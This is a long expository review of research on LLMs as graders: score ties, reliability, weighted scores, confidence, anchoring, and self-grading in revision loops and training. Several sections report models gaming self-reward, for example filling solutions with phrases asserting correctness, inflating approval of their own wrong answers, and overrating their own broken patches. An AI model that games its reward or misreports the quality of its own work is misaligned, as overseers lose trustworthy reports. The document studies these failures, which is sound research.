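The chance that two drafts tie is p₁² + p₂² + …, where p₁ is the share of outputs that get the first score, p₂ the share that get the second, and so on. If a grader gives a 7 to 10% of drafts, an 8 to 50% and a 9 to 40%, the chance of a tie is 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 42%. If it used all ten scores equally often, the chance would be only 10%. Haiku's shares of 0.6 and 0.4 give 52%.

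Ties do more damage when a program has to pick the best of several drafts, because it needs a single winner. The chance of getting one is:

chance of a single top score = sum over all scores of n × (share of that score) × (share of lower scores)ⁿ⁻¹

With four drafts, the grader that uses only 7, 8 and 9 has to break a tie for the top score at random about 65% of the time, compared with 19% for the grader that uses ten values equally. With eight drafts, the figures rise to 91% and 35%. Writing more drafts makes it more likely that one of them is excellent, but it also makes a grader whose scores crowd together less able to pick that draft out, though the grader can still avoid the drafts it scored 7 or 8.

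Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this cost. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts from 0 to 100. The answers came from Llama models, so this was not self-grading. The measure of success compares the grader's pick with a random pick and with the best possible one:

recovery = (quality of the grader's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random pick)

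For example, four answers might be worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick is worth 0.74 on average. A grader that ties the first two at the top gets 0.80 on average, which recovers about 37% of the gap between a random pick and the best answer. GPT-5 actually recovered 21.0%.

GPT-5 used about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of pairs tied. If it had used 20 scores equally often and independently, only 5% of pairs would have tied. It probably used some scores far more than others, and its scores for answers to the same prompt were not independent, since about 74% of the variation in scores was between prompts. That variation also explains why GPT-5 looked better on the usual check, the correlation with reference scores across all answers, which was 0.47. Among answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for picking a winner, the correlation was only 0.27.

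GPT-5 often had a real preference between answers that it had scored equally. Landesberg also had GPT-5 compare answers directly, on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though 500 of the pairs were deliberately easy. When GPT-5's numeric scores had tied but the reference scores differed, it picked the better answer 78.5% of the time. Landesberg warns that the gains were less consistent when GPT-5 had to choose among four answers.

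A finer scale is a less reliable remedy. Girrbach and colleagues' results for the two scales show what happened to the ties:

| Grader | Scale | Agreed with GPT-4 | Tied | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale helps only if the grader can distinguish between outputs it would otherwise score the same. With ten scores available, Llama's ties fell by 15 percentage points, and about 11 of those points went to agreement. InternLM's ties fell by 35 points, but these split about evenly between agreement and disagreement, as they would if the ties had been broken at random.

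### What bunching does to reliability coefficients

Researchers often report a reliability coefficient to show that scores are consistent. In its basic form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality:

reliability = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of the errors)

If four drafts have true scores of 3, 5, 6 and 8, the variance of those scores is 3.25. A grader whose errors have a variance of 1 then has a reliability of 3.25 / 4.25, or 0.76. If the true scores are instead 8, 8, 9 and 9, their variance is 0.25, and the same grader with the same error variance has a reliability of 0.20. A low reliability coefficient may therefore mean only that the outputs were about equally good.

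Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrated this with KR-20, a reliability coefficient for yes-or-no checklists:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) for each item / variance of total scores)

K is the number of items and p is the share of answers that satisfy an item. With ten items that are each satisfied by half the answers, the sum of p(1 − p) is 2.5. If the total scores have a variance of 2.5, KR-20 is 0, and if they have a variance of 5, it is 0.56. KR-20 therefore depends largely on the spread of the total scores.

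Zhu built 180 usable science answers so that the correct verdict on every checklist item was known, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them. Haiku was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts, nearly always because it accepted something that was missing. Haiku's verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.522 and the error-free verdicts had one of 0.523, so a perfect grader would have looked no more reliable. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

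Exact agreement between repeated gradings can make a grader look more useful than it is. A grader that gives everything an 8 agrees with itself every time, but its scores are useless for choosing between drafts. A wider spread of scores is not necessarily better. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared 42 model graders with people on tasks in Indian languages and found that training spread out the graders' scores without bringing them closer to human judgment.

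### Scale compression and regression to the mean

A grader can use many values and still compress the scale. Researchers can check for this by sorting the work by human score and comparing the model's average with the human average in each group. When Sunkavalli did this for the Portuguese essays in the essay audit, the models on average scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than the human graders did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower.

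Grouping essays by their human scores can make a model's scores look compressed even when they are not. Suppose every essay deserves a 5, but a human rater gives half of them a 4 and the other half a 6. A perfect model gives every essay a 5. It then appears one point too generous to the essays the human scored 4 and one point too harsh on those the human scored 6, although all the error is in the human scores.

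Whenever a score contains chance error, the lowest scores include more than their share of unlucky essays, and the highest more than their share of lucky ones. A second score for these essays will tend to be closer to the average, whoever gives it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

A second human rater solves the problem, because one rater's scores can be used to sort the essays and the other's as the standard for the model. In the example, if the second rater makes independent errors of the same size, half of the essays that the first rater gave a 4 get a 4 from the second rater and half get a 6. Their average is 5, the same as the model's, so the false compression disappears.

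Sunkavalli could run this check on the English essays because each had two trained raters. On two of the four sets, all eleven models did compress the scale. The third set showed no compression. On the fourth, a set of long stories, the typical model was relatively more generous to strong essays, which is the opposite of compression. The figures of +62 and −216 for the Portuguese essays, which had only one human score each, are therefore probably too large.

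The same caution applies to the clock drawings, which Zhang and colleagues selected by their human scores. Some drawings that people scored 0 may have deserved a 1, and a grader can only be wrong about a true 0 by scoring it too high. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a vision model trained on human-scored drawings. GPT-5's average score rose more slowly with the human score than the vision model's did, but the slopes differed by only 0.049. GPT-5 erred toward the middle of the scale on 34.0% of drawings, compared with 25.6% for the vision model. GPT-5 does seem to avoid the ends of the scale, but less than it appears to from the raw counts.

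Judging outputs with software tests avoids this kind of human error, so GPT-5's inflated scores for its own broken patches are cleaner evidence that scores are compressed at the low end.

### What the likeliest number leaves out

Some outputs tie in their written scores even though the model's probabilities for the possible scores differ. On a scale of 1 to 9, each score is a single token with its own probability. With the most common grading setting, the model writes the most likely score and the other probabilities are discarded.

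Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the scores for two drafts:

| | 7 | 8 | 9 | Likeliest score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 8 | 7.80 |
| Draft 2 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8 | 8.35 |

Both drafts get an 8, although the model leans toward 7 for the first and toward 9 for the second. The weighted score keeps this information:

weighted score = sum over all scores of score × probability of that score

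For draft 1 this is 7 × 0.30 + 8 × 0.60 + 9 × 0.10 = 7.80.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of responses where the better one was known, counting a tie as half right. The weighted score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the models gave a score without explaining it first, weighting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a large test set from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

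Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the weighted scores were right on 72% of those. Guessing would be right on 50% of them, so breaking ties added 22 percentage points on 17% of pairs, or 3.7 of the 4 points overall. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points. With a scale of 1 to 99 instead, GPT-4o's ties rose slightly, to 20% of pairs.

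The gain from weighting shrinks if the model explains its verdict before scoring, because the explanation largely determines the score. When GPT-4o explained first, its probabilities concentrated on fewer scores, and weighting added only 2.3 points. This limits the method for current models, which usually reason first. An alternative is to grade each output several times and average the scores, which captures disagreement between lines of reasoning. This can take a lot of compute. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* averages 64 runs per solution for the gpt-oss graders.

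Girrbach and colleagues tested weighting on newer open models, using ten collections of paired responses. They also had each grader score responses by 22 models to 1,000 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with GPT-5 Mini's.

| Grader | Pairs right, written score | Pairs right, weighted score | Rank correlation, written score | Rank correlation, weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
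| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.40 | −0.15 |

Weighting helped three of these graders but made the fourth, Qwen3 14B, much worse. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models write 10 as two tokens, a 1 followed by a 0. If a program reads only the first token, it may count a likely 10 as a 1. A scale of 1 to 9 avoids that risk.

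For the three graders it helped, weighting hardly changed the correlation with people's and GPT-4's ratings of single responses. It helps by separating close alternatives, so it matters more for picking the best draft than for estimating how good a draft is.

Evidence from 2026 also favors weighting, with exceptions. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that scores based on probabilities usually beat the most likely score, but that the best range for the scale varied by grader and dataset. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two models that return probabilities instead of text. For Jev, the probability-weighted level was significantly more accurate than the most likely label on four of seven datasets and never significantly less accurate. For Decider, it was better on two and worse on two. The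 two methods also used differently worded questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting.

Researchers can also bypass the score and read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text. They train a *probe*, usually a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict quality. For Qwen3 14B, a probe ranked 78% of pairs correctly and raised the correlation with GPT-5 Mini's rankings to 0.46, so the activations contained useful information that the grader's probabilities didn't convey. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, trained probes on experts' ratings of news summaries. The probes usually agreed with the experts better than the models' written scores did.

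Part of that advantage may come from the training rather than the grader, because a probe learns from examples of what experts like, while the model has only the prompt. A probe can also learn a shortcut, such as assuming that raters prefer longer answers, so *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) measures how well length alone predicts the human verdict. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which companies don't usually give their customers.

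In these experiments, models graded work they had not written. None tested whether weighted scores or probes remove a model's leniency toward its own output, and there is no obvious reason why they would. If a model has misjudged its own patch, its probabilities will probably be too high as well.

### Confidence in one's own answer

In a common form of self-grading, a model gives an answer and then its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer is right, all in a single response. GPT-5's grading of its own patches was also worst under this arrangement.

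Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers.

| Model | Favorite value | Share of answers given that value | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% |
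| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% |

The models were not right often enough to justify their high confidence. Gemini gave 68.4% of its answers a confidence of 100, so two independent answers would tie at 100 47% of the time (0.684 squared). A score of 100 also barely helps identify which answers to trust, since Gemini was right on 79% of the questions where it claimed certainty and 78% of all questions.

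Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini. If 68% of answers tie at 100 and are barely more accurate than the rest, the AUROC for the pooled answers can't exceed about 0.57, even if the confidence values for the remaining answers rank those answers perfectly. Dai and Wang averaged their figures over three tests, which may explain some of the difference.

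This uncertainty also affects their proposed remedy, a scale of 0 to 20. It raised their measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, on which 1 is ideal, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini. The gains were consistent across models but modest. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not spread out the models' answers, which stayed near 100.

Small models' scores crowd even more. In the pre-registered study *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave seven models 524 trivia questions. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of their answers, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Average confidence was still lower on harder questions (it had a correlation of 0.50 with how easy they were), so confidence reflected difficulty to some extent.

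Cacioli also asked for confidence in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". Five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right, so that version is weak evidence on whether words work better. Its prompt included an instruction to classify confidence without reasoning or explanation, which may have distracted the models from answering. Words did much better in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), where a model that should have been uncertain claimed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% of the time on a numeric scale that ended at 5.

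Token probabilities offer another way to measure confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the confidence implied by the probabilities of the answers. The worst cases were questions on which a model was often wrong and its probabilities were spread over several answers. On easier tests, neither measure was consistently better. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of answers in Landesberg's experiment, asking it for the probability that one was better gave estimates that were off by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities.

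The candidate measures are therefore worth testing on the task at hand. The test should count ties as well as average error, because correcting the average leaves the ties in place. Someone who knows that 79% of the answers Gemini scores 100 are right can replace every 100 with a 79, but still can't tell which of those answers are wrong.

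## Earlier scores as anchors, and self-grades fed back into revision and training

A model that revises its own work often has the previous score in its context when it gives the next one. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the influence of a previously seen number on a later estimate. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People estimated 25% after seeing the wheel stop at 10, and 45% after seeing it stop at 65. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) notes that anchoring also affects courtroom sentencing, negotiation and property valuation, even among experts.

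A supervisor who looks up last year's rating before giving this year's runs a similar risk. But people tend to perform about as well from one year to the next, so last year's rating is usually informative, and a new rating close to it may be accurate. Earlier scores can even help human raters whose individual ratings are noisy. To show that an earlier score causes an error, researchers need to use one that contains no information about the work.

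### Showing a grader a failing score

Kapetanovic's team therefore drew the earlier scores at random. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts, a mixture of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight other models graded them, so this was not self-grading. The scale ran from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. Each grader saw every text under three conditions. In the first, the prompt gave no history. In the second, it described the text as a revision. In the third, it also gave an attempt number and an earlier score between 0 and just under 4, because a text that passes doesn't come back in a real revision loop. The texts never changed, so a grader that ignored the history would give the same average score in all three conditions.

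The table compares the third condition with the first. Cohen's d divides the change by the spread of the scores.

| Grader | Change in score | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
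| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight graders gave reliably lower scores, although the effect for Gemma and the largest Llama model was tiny. Llama 3.2 3B has the largest d only because its scores varied so little. Claude's scores dropped by many more points, and it failed many texts that it would otherwise have passed. The effect was much weaker for code reviews (−0.05 on average) than for the other three kinds of text (about −0.3).

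Some of this may not be anchoring. If the earlier score itself affects the new one, a lower earlier score should reduce the new score more. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when also shown an earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. The drop may have come from the information that the text had failed before, or from the attempt number. For one of the summaries, however, the new score rose by 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier one. If the relationship is linear, an earlier score of 1.0 lowered the new score by about 0.8 points and an earlier score of 3.9 lowered it by only 0.05, as expected from anchoring.

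*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already used the name "refinement-aware bias" for a change in score caused by telling the grader that an answer has been refined. In the paper's example, the score goes up. A lenient self-grader will mostly see high earlier scores. Kapetanovic's experiment can't show whether high earlier scores raise the next one, because every earlier score in it was a fail.

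The researchers tried two remedies on the same summary. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason through each criterion before scoring widened the gap between the no-history and third conditions from 0.43 to 0.63 points, and warning it to disregard earlier scores barely changed it, at 0.46. Neither remedy narrowed the gap because both also raised the no-history score. The warning raised the score in the third condition from 3.82 to 4.04, but it raised the no-history score by about as much.

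The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 had to give labels instead of numbers. The model checked whether marketing messages complied with a set of rules, and people had already labeled each message. On 219 messages, a false earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the false label. On another 222 messages, which an older model had labeled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. This suggests that a second check catches fewer of the first one's mistakes when it sees the first verdict. The most reliable remedy is to leave that verdict out of the prompt.

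Even without the history, a grading prompt can still contain scores, such as those attached to example answers. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that adding one example of a 4-point answer to a grading prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

### When a supplied score changes the reasons

An earlier score can also affect the written critique. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) used 98 health professions research papers that specialists had scored from 1 to 4. Three open models reviewed and scored each paper, first without help and then with the specialists' score in the prompt. The correct score made the models more accurate in all seven setups the researchers analyzed. For Llama 3.1 405B, exact agreement with the specialists rose from 64% to 84%.

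The supplied score had a fairly weak effect on the models' own scores. When the researchers supplied each score from 1 to 4 in turn, the model's own score matched it 32% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if the model had ignored it.

When a supplied score led a model to change its own score, the reasons in its review changed too. If the model raised a score that had been too low, the review usually gained praise and lost criticism. If it correctly lowered a score, the review made fewer claims that the work was novel or world-leading. Reviews whose scores stayed wrong changed much less in these respects.

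Preiss and Yang describe downward corrections as the harder kind, but their counts show no difference. The supplied score corrected 31 of 68 scores that were too low and 38 of 82 that were too high, which is 46% in both cases. The difference was in the content of the reviews. For papers that a model had underrated, its reviews covered about three-quarters of the strengths that the specialists had listed. For papers it had overrated, they covered less than a quarter of the weaknesses, even when the score came down to the right value. A model can therefore lower a score without finding the faults that justify the lower score. (Another model matched the reviews' points to the specialists' points, and nobody has checked its matching against expert judgment.)

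People wrote these papers, so this is evidence about model grading in general rather than self-grading. If self-grading works the same way, a critique that a model writes after seeing a score is weak evidence that the score is right.

### Around the revision loop

In a revision loop, the model writes a draft, scores it, writes a critique, revises the draft and scores the new version. The loop stops when the score is high enough or the maximum number of rounds is reached. In one common design, the model keeps a revision only if it scores higher than the previous version.

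That rule inflates scores even when the grader has no bias. Suppose every version of an essay is worth a 5, and each self-grade is equally likely to be a 4 or a 6. The first draft gets 5 on average. After one revision, the chance that at least one of the two versions got a 6 is three in four, so the version the model keeps averages 5.5. After three revisions the average is about 5.9, although the essay is still worth a 5. Grading the final version again from scratch removes this inflation, because the new error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Regrading doesn't help if the model misses the same mistake every time.

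Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, documented both problems in six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2. The models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Each model then listed the errors in its own translation, deducting one point for a minor error and five for a major one, down to a minimum score of −25. It revised the translation for ten rounds and kept only the revisions that it scored higher. For most of the experiment, the researchers used an automatic comparison with a reference translation in place of human judgment. By that measure, the models' self-grades became more inflated over the rounds.

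A graduate student also scored 50 of the Yoruba translations by each of three models, before the first revision and after the tenth. GPT-4's self-grades exceeded the student's scores by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end. For Gemini the excess grew from 9.6 to 17.6, and for GPT-3.5 from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations became more fluent but no more accurate. In one, GPT-4 turned a sentence about mice that used to have diabetes into one about rats that had developed it. Both GPT-4 and the human scored this −11. Two revisions later the mistake remained and the human still gave −11, but GPT-4 gave a perfect 0.

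Some of this growth probably came from the rule for keeping revisions. In a separate test without revision, models wrote several translations of each sentence and kept the one with the highest self-grade. Llama 2 7B's excess rose from 8.8 points with one translation to 20.9 with 32. The models' translations improved with feedback from a program that could see the reference translation, so they could revise well when they knew where the errors were.

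More recent work also suggests that finding errors is the hard part. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. It used simple instructions, such as writing everything in capital letters, so that a program could confirm that a draft broke the instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. The model that had written the draft rejected 15.3% of these good edits, and a different model in a new conversation rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to 2.7), so the models showed no clear attachment to their own drafts. The four models were not the strongest available, and the model in the new conversation always came from another family, so the comparison does not separate the effect of authorship from differences in severity between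 models.

A revision loop can't fix errors that the model doesn't report. *ATLAS* (2026) found that in a standard loop, the model often judged its first draft correct, so most questions got only one round of feedback. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three coding agents produced 117 research papers and could revise their work at each stage, but they spent almost none of their time doing so. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers 5.45 out of 10 on average, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference (5.42). Graders that could also inspect the code and logs scored them 0.85 points lower, although some of that drop may be because these graders were stricter. The researchers judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference.

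More rounds of revision don't necessarily help. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) tracked farming advice for Japanese rice growers through ten rounds. Crop scientists' average score rose from 3.68 to 4.91 by the third round, then fell to 2.64 by the tenth. Model graders' scores rose from 4.78 to a peak of 6.21 in the fourth round, then fell to 5.18 by the tenth. They exceeded the scientists' scores by 1.1 points at the start and 2.5 at the end. Stopping at the model graders' peak would have been only one round too late, but comparing just their first and last scores would have suggested that the advice had improved. In *GIER* (2025), most of the gains also came in the first three rounds. When the task was to check scientific claims, the model's explanations improved but its verdicts became no more accurate.

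Some revision loops do improve the output. In *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026), models translated mathematics into a formal language over six rounds, and human evaluation confirmed that the translations gradually improved. A program can check much of what makes a formal statement valid, which may explain why this task went better than translating Yoruba.

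Without such a check, improving a score at every step can still make the work worse, even if the score never overrates anything. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for programs that face tests with a time limit. Suppose a program can solve six tasks, but all too slowly to count, so it scores 0. Each update makes one solution fast enough to count and breaks another of the slow ones. After three updates, the program scores 3 but can solve only three of the six tasks.

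### Self-grades as training rewards

An inflated self-grade in a revision loop affects one piece of work, but in training it changes the model that will write all the later ones. The best-known early example of training a model on its own grades is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Llama 2 70B wrote four responses to each prompt and scored each one out of 5 three times, and the researchers averaged the three scores. They paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model to make the first more likely relative to the second, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). They then repeated these steps with the updated model.

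Two rounds of this raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. Its responses more than doubled in length, which may have helped, but the researchers also preferred the later versions in a small blind test. The model became slightly better at grading responses written by people. Its agreement with human judgments of which of two responses was better rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, but this doesn't show that its self-grades improved. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

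The method can tolerate some grading errors better than others because only the comparison between two answers matters:

difference in self-grades = difference in quality + (excess for the first answer − excess for the second)

If a model overrates all its answers by the same amount, the excess cancels here, as it does under Group Relative Policy Optimization, so the training pairs are the same as with accurate grades. But the excess can do harm when a pass mark converts scores to pass or fail. Zhou's experiment, in which training raised a model's self-approval but not its accuracy, paired answers the model had passed with answers it had failed. A grader lenient enough to pass every answer would produce no pairs.

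Scores that cluster together cause the same loss by producing ties. Yuan and colleagues had to discard a pair when its two scores were equal, and averaging three gradings made this less common. Ties are much harder to avoid with yes-or-no verdicts. The model can't learn from a question when all its answers get the same verdict, and this happens more often as the model approves more of its own answers. If it passes 72% of its answers and its verdicts are independent, four answers to the same question will all get the same verdict about 27% of the time. If it passes 94%, this happens 78% of the time.

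Self-grading is most harmful when it inflates the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones, a pattern Khullar's team found when models graded their own code. If a wrong answer ends up scoring higher than a right one, training will make the wrong answer more likely. If the right answer still scores higher but by a smaller margin, training methods that use the size of the difference will favor it less strongly.

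### Training runs that went wrong

At first, self-grades can work almost as well as an answer key. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems, with a reward based on the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to what training with known answers achieved. Some of that gain may have come from learning to present answers in the required format, which the untrained model often fails to do.

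When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The model had started to fill its solutions with stock phrases asserting that the answer must be correct, and it graded those solutions as correct. Averaging its grades with those of three other models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse in accuracy. Including the correct answer in the grading prompt for 1% of the problems largely prevented it.

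In Zhou's data, the Qwen3 model passed 96% of its right answers both before and after training on its own grades, but the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 65% to 91%. Practically all of the increase was therefore for wrong answers. The inflation didn't appear in a control run that differed only in rewarding matches with the answer key, so the self-grades caused it rather than training in general.

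Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning, so there were many wrong answers to exploit. The gap between a model's approval of its own answers and its true accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 0.09. This limit also helps explain why Rentschler and Roberts saw such good results before the collapse, since their model wrote out full solutions and soon got most of them right.

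Outside graders accepted more of the wrong answers as well. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and Gemma 3 12B accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to agree, 55% of the wrong answers passed after training. Using that rule as the reward made things worse, because the model learned to write wrong answers that all three would accept.

Other researchers have tried to train the grader along with the model. Meta-Rewarding, a follow-up to self-rewarding training, has the model also grade its own grading and learn from those grades (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) found that a model learned to exploit a fixed grader, and that training the grader as well substantially reduced this, even when the system generated the training data itself. Rewarding the answer a model gives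 most often avoids grading, but *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the model then converges on its most likely answer, even if that answer is wrong.

Zhou's remedy was to make the grader write down its own answer before judging the one it was given. In a test of 128 problems, a grader told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain still passed 72% of the wrong answers. When the same model had to commit to its own answer first, it passed 1.2%. Zhou then used a stricter version as the reward, in which the grader solved the problem without seeing the model's answer and passed that answer only if the two matched. In three training runs, this grader passed none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the inflation but left the model's accuracy about the same.

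Having the grader commit to its own answer first works only if it can solve the problem. Zhou's grader got 93% of the school problems right with reasoning switched on. On programming tasks, committing to an answer first helped the larger graders but made the smallest one worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. This method also needs answers that a program can match, so nobody yet knows how to apply it to an essay or a plan.

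## Correcting scores against trusted outside grades

A program can check a proof or a patch, but not most essays or plans. For those, people can grade a sample, called a reference set, and use these trusted grades to correct the model's scores for the rest. The usual corrections come from educational testing, where test makers use them to put scores from two versions of an exam on one scale.

### Three corrections

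The simplest correction subtracts the model's average excess, or offset:

corrected score = score − (model's mean − trusted mean)

A linear correction also matches the spread:

corrected score = trusted mean + (trusted standard deviation / model's standard deviation) × (score − model's mean)

Percentile matching, which test makers call equipercentile equating, replaces each score with the trusted score at the same percentile. If the model gives 20% of the reference set a 6 or less, and 20% of the trusted scores are 1 or less, a 6 becomes a 1.

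In this example, a model has scored a reference set of five outputs on a scale of 1 to 10. The model's mean score is 8 and the trusted mean is 6, so the offset is 2. The trusted scores are twice as spread out as the model's.

| | Trusted score | Model's score | Offset | Linear | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Output 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
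| Output 4 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Output 5 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Typical error | | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. The offset leaves output 1 three points too high because the model overrated the weakest output most. The linear correction reduces this error by doubling every score's distance from the mean. Percentile matching assigns the trusted scores to the outputs in the order the model ranked them. All three methods still wrongly rank output 4 above output 3.

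Percentile matching has the smallest error here, but these are the outputs it learned from. A fair test needs outputs outside the reference set.

### Results for the essay graders

Sunkavalli ran such a test on the Portuguese essays from the audit of twelve models, basing each correction on 100 human-scored essays and measuring the error on 400 others. The pass/fail columns are for Amazon's Nova Lite, the strictest of the low-cost models, with a pass mark of 600 out of 1000.

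| Correction | Typical error, average of all models (points) | Essays Nova Lite wrongly failed | Essays Nova Lite wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Percentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The difference between the offset and linear corrections is too small to be sure of. Both greatly reduce wrongful fails, but they also pass many essays that should fail. Nova Lite still gets 26% of all essays wrong, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve models should make pass/fail decisions unassisted.

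Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for percentile matching to overfitting, meaning that it learned quirks of the 100 reference essays. The arithmetic suggests another cause. If corrected scores have the same mean and spread as the human scores, and a correlation of r with them, then:

average squared error = 2 × (1 − r) × variance of the human scores

A line fitted to make the squared error as small as possible multiplies the slope of the linear correction by r, which gives:

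average squared error = (1 − r²) × variance of the human scores

The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the models' correlations with them averaged .515. With these values, the first formula gives a typical error of 177 points and the second gives 154. These are almost exactly the audit's figures for percentile matching and the linear correction, respectively. Percentile matching would therefore have done about as badly with unlimited reference essays. The audit's linear correction was probably a fitted line of the second kind, not one that matched the spread. Giving every essay the average human score would have produced a typical error of 180 points.

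The fitted line has a smaller error because it pulls scores toward the mean. This also restricts the range, leaving the corrected scores with a standard deviation of about 93 points, half that of the human scores. Percentile matching restores the full range. It passes the same share of essays as the human graders did, but not always the same essays, so it wrongly fails as many as it wrongly passes.

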